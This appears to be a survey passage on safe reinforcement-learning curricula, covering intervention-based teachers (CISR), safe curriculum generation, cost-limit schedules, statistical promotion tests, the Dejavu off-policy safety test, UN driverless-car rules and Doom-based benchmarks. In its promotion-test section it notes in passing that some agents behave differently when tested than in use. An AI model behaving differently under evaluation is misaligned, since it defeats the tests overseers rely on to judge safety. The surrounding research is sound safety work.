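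Turchetta and colleagues prove that an agent can't break the safety rules during training if two conditions hold. Every unsafe state must be a trigger state, and no single action may take the agent from a non-trigger state to an unsafe one. If the robot moves at most 20 centimetres per step, it can't cross the half-metre strip without ending a step in it, and the teacher then moves it back. The guarantee holds however bad the policy is, but it fails if a cyclist comes round a corner and hits the robot within one step, because the robot was not in a trigger state beforehand.

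A second result covers what happens when the teacher leaves. It requires that

$$\tau + d_{\text{teacher}} \le d$$

where τ is the highest permitted average number of interventions per episode, *d*<sub>teacher</sub> is the highest permitted average number of accidents with the teacher present, and *d* is the limit without the teacher. On its own, the agent can have an accident where the teacher used to intervene, or where the teacher would have failed to help. At worst, every episode that needed an intervention now ends in an accident. If a trained robot needs 0.03 interventions and has 0.01 accidents per delivery, it will have at most 0.04 accidents per delivery alone, which is within a limit of 0.05. The result applies only to policies that meet the teacher's limits, and an agent may finish its training without finding one.

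These results say nothing about which safeguard to use first. The teacher works that out by training one agent after another:

1. Choose a sequence of safeguards, and thresholds for moving from each one to the next. The agent moves on when its average reward is high enough and it needs few enough interventions.
2. Train a new agent from scratch with this curriculum.
3. Score the finished agent.
4. Use the scores so far to predict which curriculum is worth trying next, and repeat.

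A curriculum that changes safeguards once has only four numbers to adjust, which keeps the search short. Two of them identify the safeguards, and the other two are thresholds.

### Frozen Lake and why gentle rescues stop helping

Turchetta and colleagues first tested CISR in Frozen Lake, a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into water. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in the direction it chose only 80% of the time and otherwise slides to one side. Two "soft" safeguards returned the agent to its previous position, one when it came within one square of the water and the other when it came within two. A "hard" safeguard returned the agent to the start.

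| Training | Success without the teacher | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 77% | 3,076 |
| Soft reset, one square | 85% | 0 |
| Soft reset, two squares | 83% | 0 |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0 |
| Learned curriculum | 96% | 0 |

With soft resets, the agent soon found the goal but then stopped improving. A step towards the water delayed it only slightly, because it could carry on from almost the same place, whereas in the original environment the same mistake can end the episode. The agent therefore had little incentive to learn a route well clear of the water. Training with soft resets also allowed an average of 0.1 interventions per episode, so an agent could meet the teacher's limit and still fall into the water in one attempt in ten without the teacher.

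A hard reset gives mistakes serious consequences, as in the original environment. But an untrained agent made so many mistakes that the hard reset kept returning it to the start, and it never reached the goal. The learned curriculum began with a soft reset so that the agent could find the goal, then switched to the hard reset so that it learned to avoid situations where it needed rescuing.

### Lunar Lander

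In the second test, the agent had to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground. The ground changed in every episode, and the agent could sense its position but not its distance from the surface. The teacher intervened when the craft left a funnel-shaped region above the pad, or when it was directly over the pad and falling too fast or tilting too far. The teacher then stopped the craft, levelled it and moved it to a safer position. One safeguard used a narrow funnel and the other a wide one.

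| Training | Success without the teacher | Failures without the teacher | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow funnel | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Learned curriculum | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

Agents with the narrow funnel learned quickly but saw little of the space they would later fly through. The wide funnel was more realistic but made it harder to find the pad. The learned curriculum started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one.

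The curriculum cut failures during training from 1,228.8 per agent without a teacher to 1.6. Agents trained with the curriculum did slightly worse in this test once training was finished, but when Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, success rates averaged 89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without a teacher. The remaining failures show that the safeguards did not quite meet the conditions of the proof.

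The tables also show that most of the protection came from the safeguards rather than their order. In Frozen Lake, each safeguard alone prevented all the falls. In Lunar Lander, agents that used the narrow funnel throughout training failed less often during it than agents with the curriculum. Changing the safeguards avoided the loss of skill that a fixed safeguard would have caused.

### What CISR has to have in place

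CISR requires someone to build working safeguards before training starts. Turchetta and colleagues cite systems that stop aircraft from stalling or colliding as evidence that this is possible. They also assume that the safeguard is unavailable after training, as a laboratory's motion-capture cameras would be. If the robot could keep the safeguard, there would be less need to teach it to work without one.

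A safeguard can also be too loose. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), agents trained with a shield that blocks actions that can't be shown to be safe, with an adjustable allowance for risk. In one setting, agents crashed an average of 124 times during training when the allowance was 0.1, but 0.3 times when it was 0.001. The looser shield raised the trained agents' score only from 9.4 to 10.2.

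CISR also requires earlier agents from which the teacher can learn a curriculum. The teacher trained 30 of them for Frozen Lake. For Lunar Lander, it tried 14 curricula on ten agents each, or 140 agents. If these agents failed in training about as often as the supervised agents in the table, they had 140 to 480 failures in total, still far fewer than a single agent had without a teacher.

However, this leaves out the tests. The method allows the teacher to score agents with a safeguard in place, but in the experiments the teacher scored the finished agents without one. The final tests in Lunar Lander lasted 200,000 steps, enough for hundreds of landings, so an agent that fails one landing in ten would crash dozens of times. On real spacecraft, the tests would have done much more damage than the training.

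A curriculum learned on some agents can also work for different ones. Turchetta and colleagues reused the Lunar Lander curriculum for agents with noisy position sensors, which failed 2.95 times in training, compared with 1,651.9 times without a teacher. The teacher still had accurate readings when it rescued these agents, as it might in a laboratory. The curriculum worked about as well for agents with a smaller neural network. These results make it plausible that a teacher could learn its curriculum on simulated agents and then use it with a physical one, which Turchetta and colleagues suggest but did not test.

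*RBGA* (2026), a method for robot hands, removes help in a similar way but without a learned teacher. A guide policy takes part in training less and less until the agent acts alone. The method also tracks how much of the episode's permitted cost is left. With this tracking, the agent met its cost limit earlier in training and earned as much reward as without it.

### Choosing safer tasks

Where no safeguard is available, a curriculum can try to avoid tasks that lead the agent into danger. Ordinary curricula don't do this, because they choose tasks based on reward or learning progress.

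Koprulu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze in which the agent starts at the bottom left and must reach goals along the top. A large hazardous area lies between the start and the goals, and a safe corridor runs up the right-hand side. CURROT moves practice goals towards the target goals by the shortest route, as long as the agent earns enough reward. Here, that route crosses the hazard. Practice goals inside the hazard are close to the start, so an agent that ignores the danger reaches them easily and earns a high reward.

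Meanwhile, the learning algorithm is designed to keep cost within the limit. The agent can enter the hazard to reach the practice goals, which breaks the limit, or stay out and fail to reach them. The curriculum therefore conflicts with the cost limit. The cause is similar to that in the earlier maze, where straight-line distance was a poor guide for CURROT, but here the agent has to go around a hazard instead of a wall.

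Koprulu and colleagues propose a method called SCG, for "safe curriculum generation", which adds a condition to CURROT's:

$$C(\pi, c) \le \tilde{d} \quad \text{wherever } p(c) > 0$$

*C*(π, *c*) is the expected cost in context *c*, *p* is the training distribution, and *d̃* is a cost threshold for each context. The agent should now practise only where it earns enough reward at a low enough cost. An untrained agent may not manage both anywhere, so SCG works in three phases:

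1. **Safety.** SCG keeps the contexts in which the agent incurred the least cost and tries new ones near them, until the median cost of the stored contexts falls below the threshold.
2. **Performance.** It then favours the contexts with the highest rewards, until the median reward also passes its threshold.
3. **Approach to the target.** Finally, it moves the contexts towards the target as CURROT does, but keeps only those that pass both tests.

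A curriculum can move gradually from safety to performance by shifting weight from low cost to high reward. In the maze, SCG first chose goals that the agent could satisfy from far away, then moved them up the safe corridor and required more precision.

### How SCG compared with other curricula

The experiments covered the maze, a simulated car driving around hazards to a goal, and a robot pushing a box past hazards and a dead end. The cost limit was zero in all three. Koprulu and colleagues compared SCG with five existing curricula, including CURROT and level replay, and with training directly on the target tasks. They also made two simple safe versions of CURROT, one that considered only cost and one that subtracted cost from reward. Every method used the same constrained learning algorithm.

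SCG was the only method whose trained agents had zero cost and the highest median success rate in all three tasks. In each task, it also had the lowest violation regret of the methods that achieved both. CURROT's trained agents also had zero cost, but they matched SCG's success rate only in the maze, and CURROT had much higher violation regret during training.

In the maze, training directly on the target tasks produced the lowest violation regret, but these agents did not learn the task consistently, probably because some avoided the hazard by never trying to get past it. The two simple safe versions of CURROT had a similar problem. Some curricula designed only for faster learning were considerably more dangerous during training than no curriculum, and violation regret rose especially fast with level replay.

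SCG's violation regret was lower partly because it chose easier tasks. Koprulu and colleagues calculated how unsafely the agents would have behaved on the target tasks throughout training. In the maze, SCG's agents took longer than the other successful agents to become safe on those tasks, so a developer who moved one to the target environment too early would lose the safety benefit.

To find out which parts of SCG mattered, Koprulu and colleagues removed them one at a time in the box-pushing task:

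| Version of SCG | Violation regret | Finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Lowest | Safe and successful |
| Without the performance phase | About as low | Safe and successful, but slower to learn |
| Without the safety phase | Slightly higher | Successful, but unsafe in several runs |
| Without either phase | Highest | Less successful |

Making the method stricter did not reliably help. Halving the cost threshold for each context reduced violation regret in some runs, but the results varied more, and several agents were unsafe on the target tasks after training.

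The evidence comes from five runs per method in two of the tasks and ten in the maze. The curriculum's advantage doesn't seem to come from comparing it with a weak learning algorithm, because three other constrained algorithms also had high violation regret in the box-pushing task when trained without a curriculum.

Koprulu and colleagues say that SCG guarantees nothing about the total violation regret. It learns which contexts are dangerous from the costs the agent incurs in them, and if all the starting contexts are unsafe, it may need several rounds to find safe ones. It never takes control from the agent, so it cannot stop an accident that has begun. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* bounds how often a policy fails, but it calculates those bounds from runs in which the agent is allowed to fail. SCG could choose the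 tasks while CISR intervenes to keep the agent safe. Turchetta and colleagues mentioned such combinations as future work.

### Changing the cost limit

A designer can also keep the task and the safeguards the same and change how much cost the agent may incur. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) had noticed that costs surge early in training and that the surge is smaller with a lower limit. Their method, Simmer, described in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, therefore starts with a strict limit and loosens it to the intended one. In several of their tests, the limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5.

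Simmer also tells the agent how much cost it may still incur in the current episode. If the limit is 25 and the agent has used 10, it sees that 15 is left. Where two routes cross, a robot that has already driven through part of a hazardous area may have to take the longer route from there, while one that has avoided the area can cut through it. Without this number, both robots would observe the same situation and have to act the same way.

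One version of Simmer raises the limit on a planned schedule but lowers it again if safety costs exceed it. Another learns when to raise or lower the limit. In a task that involved swinging up a pendulum while avoiding certain angles, both versions reduced the number of episodes that broke the limit. In tests with simulated robots, the schedule generally reduced cost and left the reward about the same, but training took longer because the agent in effect learned a series of safe policies. When the limit applied only to average cost, showing the agent its remaining allowance was sometimes enough to prevent almost all violations, and adding the schedule made little further difference.

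*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) moves the limit in the opposite direction, starting at twice the intended value and lowering it steadily over 50 rounds of training. With an intended limit of 25, the agent may incur a cost of 50 at first, 37.5 after 25 rounds and 25 from round 50 onwards. Zhang and Guo relax the early limit because the agent's first predictions of cost are poor. A strict limit would then punish safe actions, and the agent might retreat to a small safe area before it had learned the task. In the harder of two tests, agents with a fixed limit earned much less reward, and their results varied more. The relaxed start mainly improved reward rather than safety.

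*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also begins with a loose limit, but does so to improve safety. The limit starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly. In many constrained algorithms, the adjustable penalty can rise sharply if the agent starts far above the limit. Costs then fall well below the limit, the penalty drops, and the agent becomes unsafe again. The gradual limit is meant to prevent these swings.

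In a test with a simulated racing car, the agent broke the limit during 33% of training with the gradual schedule and 65% without it. Average cost was 21 with the schedule and 36 without it. When the limit tightened two and a half times as fast, the agent broke it 63% of the time, almost as often as without the schedule.

| Schedule | Limit at the start | Main reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sootla and colleagues | Stricter than intended | Fewer violations, slower learning |
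| Zhang and Guo | Twice the intended limit | More reward on a hard task |
| Zhang and colleagues | The agent's current cost | Fewer violations |

Starting with a strict limit can reduce the first surge of violations, while starting with a loose one can reduce the swings that follow. Neither paper tested the other's schedule with its own algorithm, so there is no good evidence on which is safer. A loose limit also sacrifices less safety than it appears to, because an untrained agent exceeds the strict limit anyway. Sootla and colleagues call an initial burst of violations inevitable with their method unless the designer knows more about the environment.

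### Learning the task before its constraints

Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, go further and leave the constraints out at first. In the first stage, the reward covers only the task. In the second, the full reward applies:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + w\, r_{\text{constraints}}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the constraints matter. An agent that trains on the full reward from the start can get stuck in a policy that satisfies the constraints but doesn't do the task, like the delivery robot that never leaves its depot.

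The agent moves to the second stage once the future reward it predicts for its actions has stayed high enough for a set period. The method stores both rewards for every step, so the agent can reuse its earlier experience in the second stage.

Freitag and colleagues tested this on 15 simulated control tasks with a penalty for large movements. Without the penalty, the curriculum made no difference, as expected. With a heavy penalty, agents without the curriculum failed to learn several tasks at all, including running on two legs, while agents with it usually learned them. The benefit disappeared when the researchers erased the agent's neural networks between stages but hardly changed when they erased its stored experience, so it came from having already learned the task.

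They also trained a simulated mobile robot to reach a goal among obstacles while driving smoothly, at a set speed and close to a planned path. The curriculum again raised the success rate, especially when these constraints were heavily weighted. Neither stage included a penalty for collisions, because earlier tests had shown that it discouraged exploration without producing better final policies. A collision only ended the episode, so the robot lost its chance of the reward for reaching the goal. Running the first stage on a real pavement could therefore injure people. Because the constraints were about the quality of driving, the results provide little evidence about teaching an agent to avoid accidents.

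### Safety first or task first?

The better order depends on how harmful a violation is. Suppose the cost limit is 1 and an agent that learns the task first has costs of 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1 in five rounds of training, after which it is ready. Its violation regret is 5 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 13. An agent that learns safety first has a cost of 2 in the first round and 1 in each of the next seven, so its violation regret is 1, but it needs eight rounds. Learning safety first therefore avoids 12 units of violation but takes three more rounds, which is worthwhile if a unit of violation is worse than a quarter of a round of training.

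Putting safety first is clearly better on a street, where a violation might be a collision with a person, but in a simulator the faster order is better. All the comparisons of CISR, SCG, cost limits and two-stage rewards above took place in simulation, so a high violation regret in them did no harm but is a warning about what would happen outside it.

Even in a simulator, an agent that learns the task first may learn to cut through hazards and then have to unlearn the habit. Freitag and colleagues report that some policies that succeeded in the first stage became worse in the second. When Koprulu and colleagues skipped SCG's safety phase, most agents learned the task, but several were unsafe at the end of training. Learning the task first is therefore harmless only if the agent also completes its safety training before it leaves the simulator and tests confirm that the training worked.

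Putting safety first can produce an agent that does nothing useful. In Frozen Lake, the hard reset prevented every fall but also kept the agent from ever reaching the goal. This risk is greatest when the agent has to pass close to a hazard to reach its first reward, because a strict rule then removes the experience it needs. The risk is smaller when rewards are frequent or when easier goals can be placed along a safe route, as in SCG's maze.

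CISR's curriculum for Frozen Lake let the agent find the goal behind a forgiving safeguard and only later made the consequences of mistakes more severe, so the agent learned the task without falling. With a reliable safeguard, a real robot could learn in the same order. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a policy trained under constraints can still propose unsafe actions, so the robot may need to keep some protection after training. Without a safeguard, the first burst of violations has to happen in simulation, and the developer has to be sure that it is over before the robot reaches the street.

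## When is an agent ready for a more realistic stage?

Before a delivery robot moves from simulated pedestrians to real ones, it should have to pass a check called a *promotion test*. For this test, developers can simply count training steps or calculate a statistical limit on how much harm the robot is likely to do.

### Step counts and score thresholds

The simplest rule is to promote the agent after a fixed number of training steps. This requires no measurements, but the agent may move on before it has learned the stage, or keep practising long after it has. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a score threshold instead, in a method called incremental curriculum learning. A simulated robot has to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a room in the right order, and the number of tiles grows over the curriculum.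 The robot leaves the first lesson when its average reward passes 1.0, and the lesson with up to 18 tiles when the average passes 6.5. Average reward produced a better agent than the other promotion signals tested, including the number of steps the robot took.

The robot gains a point for each correct tile, loses a point for each wrong tile or collision, and loses a tiny amount at every step. If it visits nine correct tiles, hits two obstacles and loses 0.4 points for time, it scores 6.6. That score passes the highest threshold, although the safety requirement in the same paper is zero collisions.

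After training, Hodge and colleagues ran the robot 50 times in each of 512 random layouts, and it completed the task in about four fifths of the runs. They then used language models to design harder layouts, including one with obstacles clustered around the starting point. The robot completed 43 of its 50 runs there but hit obstacles 144 times. A test of whether an agent is safe enough for a more realistic stage therefore has to measure safety violations, such as collisions, separately from task completion.

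### Why rare harm takes so many trials to rule out

An average score is even less useful for detecting harm that happens rarely. Suppose a robot scores 10 points for each safe delivery and −10 for each trip on which it injures somebody. If it injures somebody on one trip in 1,000, its average score is 9.98 instead of 10, and ordinary variation between trips would hide the difference.

Developers can count injuries instead. If the robot causes an injury on a fraction *F* of its trips, the probability of *n* trips in a row without one is (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *F* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this is just under 5%. Developers who see no injuries in 3,000 independent trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For a confidence level *C*, the number of harmless trials they need is

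$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

At 95% confidence, the number of injury-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the injury rate developers want to rule out, so showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials. If one injury occurs during the test, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the policy stays the same throughout and that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in the next stage. We would learn little about how an agent behaves on a crowded pavement from 3,000 trips along an empty one. The agent must also behave in the test as it would in use, and some agents do not. In a simulator, 3,000 trials are easy to run, but they only put an upper bound on the rate of simulated injuries.

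### Testing cars by driving them

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this calculation to self-driving cars, starting from the death rate on US roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Developers would presumably update the software many times in those years, and strictly speaking each update would restart the count.

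The test is feasible for more common events. US drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury, which would take two months. However, a real fleet will have some accidents, and measuring a rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, which would take about 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

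These figures treat the test drives as the only evidence. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to that earlier confidence. For example, suppose engineers think there is a 90% chance that a robot injures somebody on one trip in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it does so on one trip in 1,000. After 3,000 trips without an injury, they should be 99.4% sure of the lower rate.

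The result depends on the initial 90%. If that figure came from a simulator that leaves out ice, 3,000 trips in summer would do nothing to correct it. Earlier evidence can reduce the driving needed, but developers then have to justify that evidence.

### Testing a new policy without running it

Running a policy in the target environment gives the most direct evidence about it, but may endanger people. If a new robot injures somebody on one trip in 100, a test of 3,000 trips would injure about 30 people unless the developers stopped it early.

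Tangri and Calliess avoid this with a method called Dejavu. It requires a policy that already works safely in the target environment, which they call the baseline and which could be an older controller. Dejavu uses recordings of the baseline to predict how much harm a new policy, the candidate, would do in the same place:

1. Train the candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, and then stop changing it.
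2. Reweight the real recordings of the baseline to estimate the candidate's cost.
3. Calculate an upper bound on that cost. If the bound is within the cost limit, promote the candidate.
4. If not, collect more recordings of the baseline and check again.
5. If the data budget runs out, or success looks too unlikely, reject the candidate and keep the baseline.

After a rejection, the next candidate can use the same recordings. A promoted candidate becomes the new baseline, and recording starts over.

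### Reweighting the recordings

Suppose that at a narrow gap the baseline slows down 80% of the time and the candidate 70% of the time, and that each otherwise keeps its speed. The candidate keeps its speed 1.5 times as often (30% versus 20%), so Dejavu gives a weight of 1.5 to the recorded runs in which the baseline kept its speed. It gives a weight of 0.875 (70% divided by 80%) to the runs in which the baseline slowed down.

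If keeping speed leads to a collision 10% of the time and slowing down never does, the baseline's collision rate is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The reweighted estimate for the candidate is 2% × 1.5 = 3%, which matches its actual rate of 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. The developers don't need to know how likely a collision is after either action, because the recordings already reflect it.

For a run with many decisions, Dejavu multiplies the ratios:

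$$X = \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_t\, c_t, \qquad w_t = \prod_{i \le t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is the cost at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and each fraction compares how likely the two policies are to take the recorded action. The average of *X* over many runs approaches the candidate's real expected cost.

The simulator doesn't appear in this formula, so a poor simulator can't make an unsafe candidate look safe. At worst, it will produce candidates that fail the test or need more data to pass.

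However, the baseline has to choose its actions partly at random. If it always slows down at the gap, the recordings contain no information about what happens when it keeps its speed. The weights can also become so large that a few runs dominate the estimate. For example, ten ratios of 1.5 multiply to about 58. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalise candidates during training for moving far from the baseline, and cap the combined weight at about 2.7.

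### A bound that developers can check at any time

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If developers check the bound after every batch of data and stop as soon as it looks good, they have many chances to be misled by a lucky result.

Dejavu uses a bound that works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the candidate's average cost is below some value *m*. After each run, the gambler's money changes from *K*<sub>*n*−1</sub> to

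$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\bigl(1 + \lambda\,(m - Y_n)\bigr)$$

*Y*<sub>*n*</sub> is the reweighted cost of the run on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the size of the bet. If *m* is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, a run with a cost of 0 multiplies the money by 1.05, and a run with a cost of 1 multiplies it by 0.55. If the true average is 0.1, the gambler breaks even on average, and the probability of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

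When the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the developers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the average cost is below 0.1. With these numbers, reaching 20 dollars takes 62 cost-free runs, and each run with the highest cost adds about 12 more. Dejavu sets *m* to the cost limit and adjusts the size of the bet as data arrive.

### An error budget for a whole series of tests

A developer who keeps training new policies will run many tests. If 20 unsafe candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

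Tangri and Calliess therefore set a total error budget of 0.075 for all the tests. They allot 0.0375 to the first baseline, 0.0125 to the second, 0.00625 to the third, and so on. These amounts add up to 0.075 even if the series never ends. They allow another 0.025 for the possibility that the first baseline was unsafe, so the probability that any policy in the series exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%.

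Several candidates may be tested against each baseline, so the baseline's share of the permitted error has to cover several tests. The first candidate's test gets half of the 0.0375, or about 0.019. If that candidate fails, the second candidate's test gets about 0.009. If the first candidate passes, its 0.019 carries over to the next baseline's first test, which then has 0.027 instead of 0.008. This reuse is valid because a correct promotion uses up none of the permitted error, and after a wrong promotion the guarantee has already failed. Without the carryover, the tests would keep getting stricter even after a run of successes.

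### How Dejavu performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 training runs for each. In the first, a simulated running robot was rewarded for speed but penalised for exceeding 3.21 metres per second. In the second, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding 16 hazards, and in the third, it had to cross a small frozen lake while avoiding icy tiles. The target environments were also simulated, but the training simulators were too optimistic about them. On the lake, for example, moves succeeded 50% of the time in training and 30% to 40% of the time in the target environment.

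They compared Dejavu with three other methods. CPO, the constrained algorithm mentioned earlier, learns directly in the target environment. SPiDR adds a penalty where simulators disagree and deploys its policies without a test. Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed the third method, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), in 2015. Like Dejavu, HCPI tests each candidate on recordings of an earlier policy, but it uses a fixed amount of data and applies its error allowance to each test separately.

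| Method | Safety in the target environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Often exceeded the cost limit | Highest |
| Dejavu | Within its guarantee on all three tasks | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | Safe | Lower than Dejavu |
| HCPI | Safe | Hardly improved |

SPiDR used no real data during deployment, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty for each task by trying several values in the target environment. They did not count those trials. Dejavu did not need this tuning but used an average of about 8,000 to 9,600 real episodes per training run.

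### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof assumes that the weights never reach their cap, so it doesn't strictly cover these experiments, where they did. Capping always lowers the estimated cost. After capping, an average of 80% of the total weight remained for the running robot, 92% for the hazard task and 98% for the lake. If 80% remained at every step, the estimate for the running robot could be too low by up to 20, when the cost limit was 5. The measured costs suggest that the real error was much smaller.

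Nobody may use the current baseline's recordings or test results to train or choose the next candidate, because a candidate that fits the quirks of those recordings would look safer than it is. This rules out a natural response to a rejection, which is to find what went wrong in the recordings and fix it.

Tangri and Calliess name the amount of data Dejavu needs as its main limitation. It needs more when the candidate's cost is closer to the limit. When costs vary a lot between runs, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Dejavu also needs more data than a direct test when harm is rare. For a limit of one collision per 1,000 trips, its weight cap and betting rule require about 16,000 collision-free trips at 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 trips by the candidate in a direct test. But the 16,000 trips come from a policy with a good safety record, and a delivery company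 may be making them anyway.

The guarantee also assumes that the runs are independent and that the target environment doesn't change. It limits only the average harm, so it is better suited to frequent minor harm than to rare disasters.

There may be no safe baseline when an agent first moves from simulation to the street. A slow, hand-written controller could serve as the baseline if it sometimes varied its actions at random. A person steering by remote control could not easily serve as the baseline, because Dejavu requires the exact probability of each action.

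### What regulators ask of simulation evidence

Car regulators have the same problem, since manufacturers can't prove by driving alone that a car rarely kills anyone. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. They must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria.

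The UN rules for automated driving are UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that both rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use, and a *safety case*. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as a set of claims about the car's safety, with arguments and evidence for each.

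Sources disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), CLEPA, the European car suppliers' association, expected implementation in late 2026 or early 2027. Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 for Regulation 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*.

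A simulator's credibility depends on what it is used for. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June 2026 proposal that would require manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and its limits. In a note on the draft of Regulation 185, also on GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission explains that officials may use virtual tests to confirm a manufacturer's claims, but that the tests should stay within what the simulator can do. A simulator that predicts lane-keeping well may therefore count as evidence about lane-keeping but not about driving on ice.

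The EU applies similar ideas to driver-assistance systems, where a human remains responsible for the car. The UN regulation on these systems, which the EU published on EUR-Lex, includes an annex on how to judge whether virtual tests are credible. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also published technical guidance on assessing simulators.

Regulators have not agreed on how far simulation can replace physical tests. A workshop summary on GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins among the open questions. These rules concern cars that are about to go on sale, but before each move to a more realistic stage, a developer could also ask which conditions the simulator covers, how well its predictions match real measurements under those conditions, and how large a safety margin the remaining error requires.

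### When to move an agent back

An agent can still turn out to be unsafe after it moves to a more realistic stage. Some curricula, such as CURROT and automatic domain randomisation, then make training easier again, but they work in simulation, where developers can wait for a clear trend.

Developers should demand strong evidence before promoting an agent and much weaker evidence before withdrawing it. Suppose they promote a robot to street trials because they believe it injures somebody on at most one trip in 1,000, and it injures somebody in its first 100 trips. Even if they are right about the rate, there is up to a 10% chance of at least one injury in 100 trips, so it may have been bad luck. A second injury would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of two or more at that rate is less than 0.5%, but waiting for that evidence would mean letting somebody else get hurt. If the developers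 stop after the first injury and the robot was safe after all, they lose only some time. Near misses and interventions by a supervisor happen more often than injuries, so a rise in either can give an earlier warning.

A change in conditions can also be a reason to move an agent back to an earlier stage, even without an accident. Snow, worn tyres or a new city can make earlier test results irrelevant. Dejavu keeps the baseline whenever it rejects a candidate, but it has no step for withdrawing a baseline that has become unsafe.

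The developers should first stop the robot or return it to an older policy that is still safe in the current conditions. They can then try to reproduce the failure in the simulator and, if they succeed, let the agent practise there. Hodge and colleagues suggest adding such failures to the training lessons and using them as tests before each later lesson. They would then retest the agent on new difficult cases as well as the old ones, since it may have learned to handle only the layouts it practised. They have not yet tried this.

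If the simulator can't reproduce a failure that happened on the street, the agent would probably pass the same promotion test again and then fail the same way. The developers therefore have to correct the simulator before they resume training.

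## Does a curriculum make the finished agent safer?

An agent that has few accidents in training can still have many in use. Researchers test whether a curriculum improves the finished agent by training one agent in stages and another directly on the hardest task, for the same number of steps, and then comparing them on that task. In most of these comparisons, the agent trained with a curriculum did more useful work but caused about as much harm.

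The safety-focused curricula had mixed results. Finished agents trained with CISR, the method of Turchetta and colleagues, failed less often than directly trained ones in Frozen Lake but slightly more often in Lunar Lander. SCG's agents typically reached zero cost in all three of their tasks.

### More reward at a similar cost

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) made the comparison in two tasks based on the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items, and each harmful item it picks up adds 1 to the cost. The hardest level has more harmful items, and the lights go out at intervals. In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving targets. It earns 1 point for each target it destroys, and each neutral character it kills adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last up to a minute, and the cost limit in both tasks is about 5.

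One agent trained for 100 million steps on each of three levels, and the other for 300 million steps on the hardest level. The table also shows a longer direct run from the same benchmark.

| Task | Training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Direct, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Remedy Rush | Direct, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 |
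| Collateral Damage | Direct, 300 million steps | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Curriculum, 300 million steps | 15.32 | 5.22 |
| Collateral Damage | Direct, 500 million steps | 14.51 | 4.97 |

For the same number of steps, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush, but the agent also picked up about one more harmful item per episode. In Collateral Damage, the reward rose by a third and the cost hardly changed.

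The training algorithm, PPOPID, partly explains why the cost didn't fall. It adjusts the penalty to keep the cost close to the limit, so any extra skill raises the reward instead of lowering the cost. A developer who wanted less harm could set a lower limit, and a more skilled agent might still do useful work within it. Tomilin and colleagues did not test this with a curriculum.

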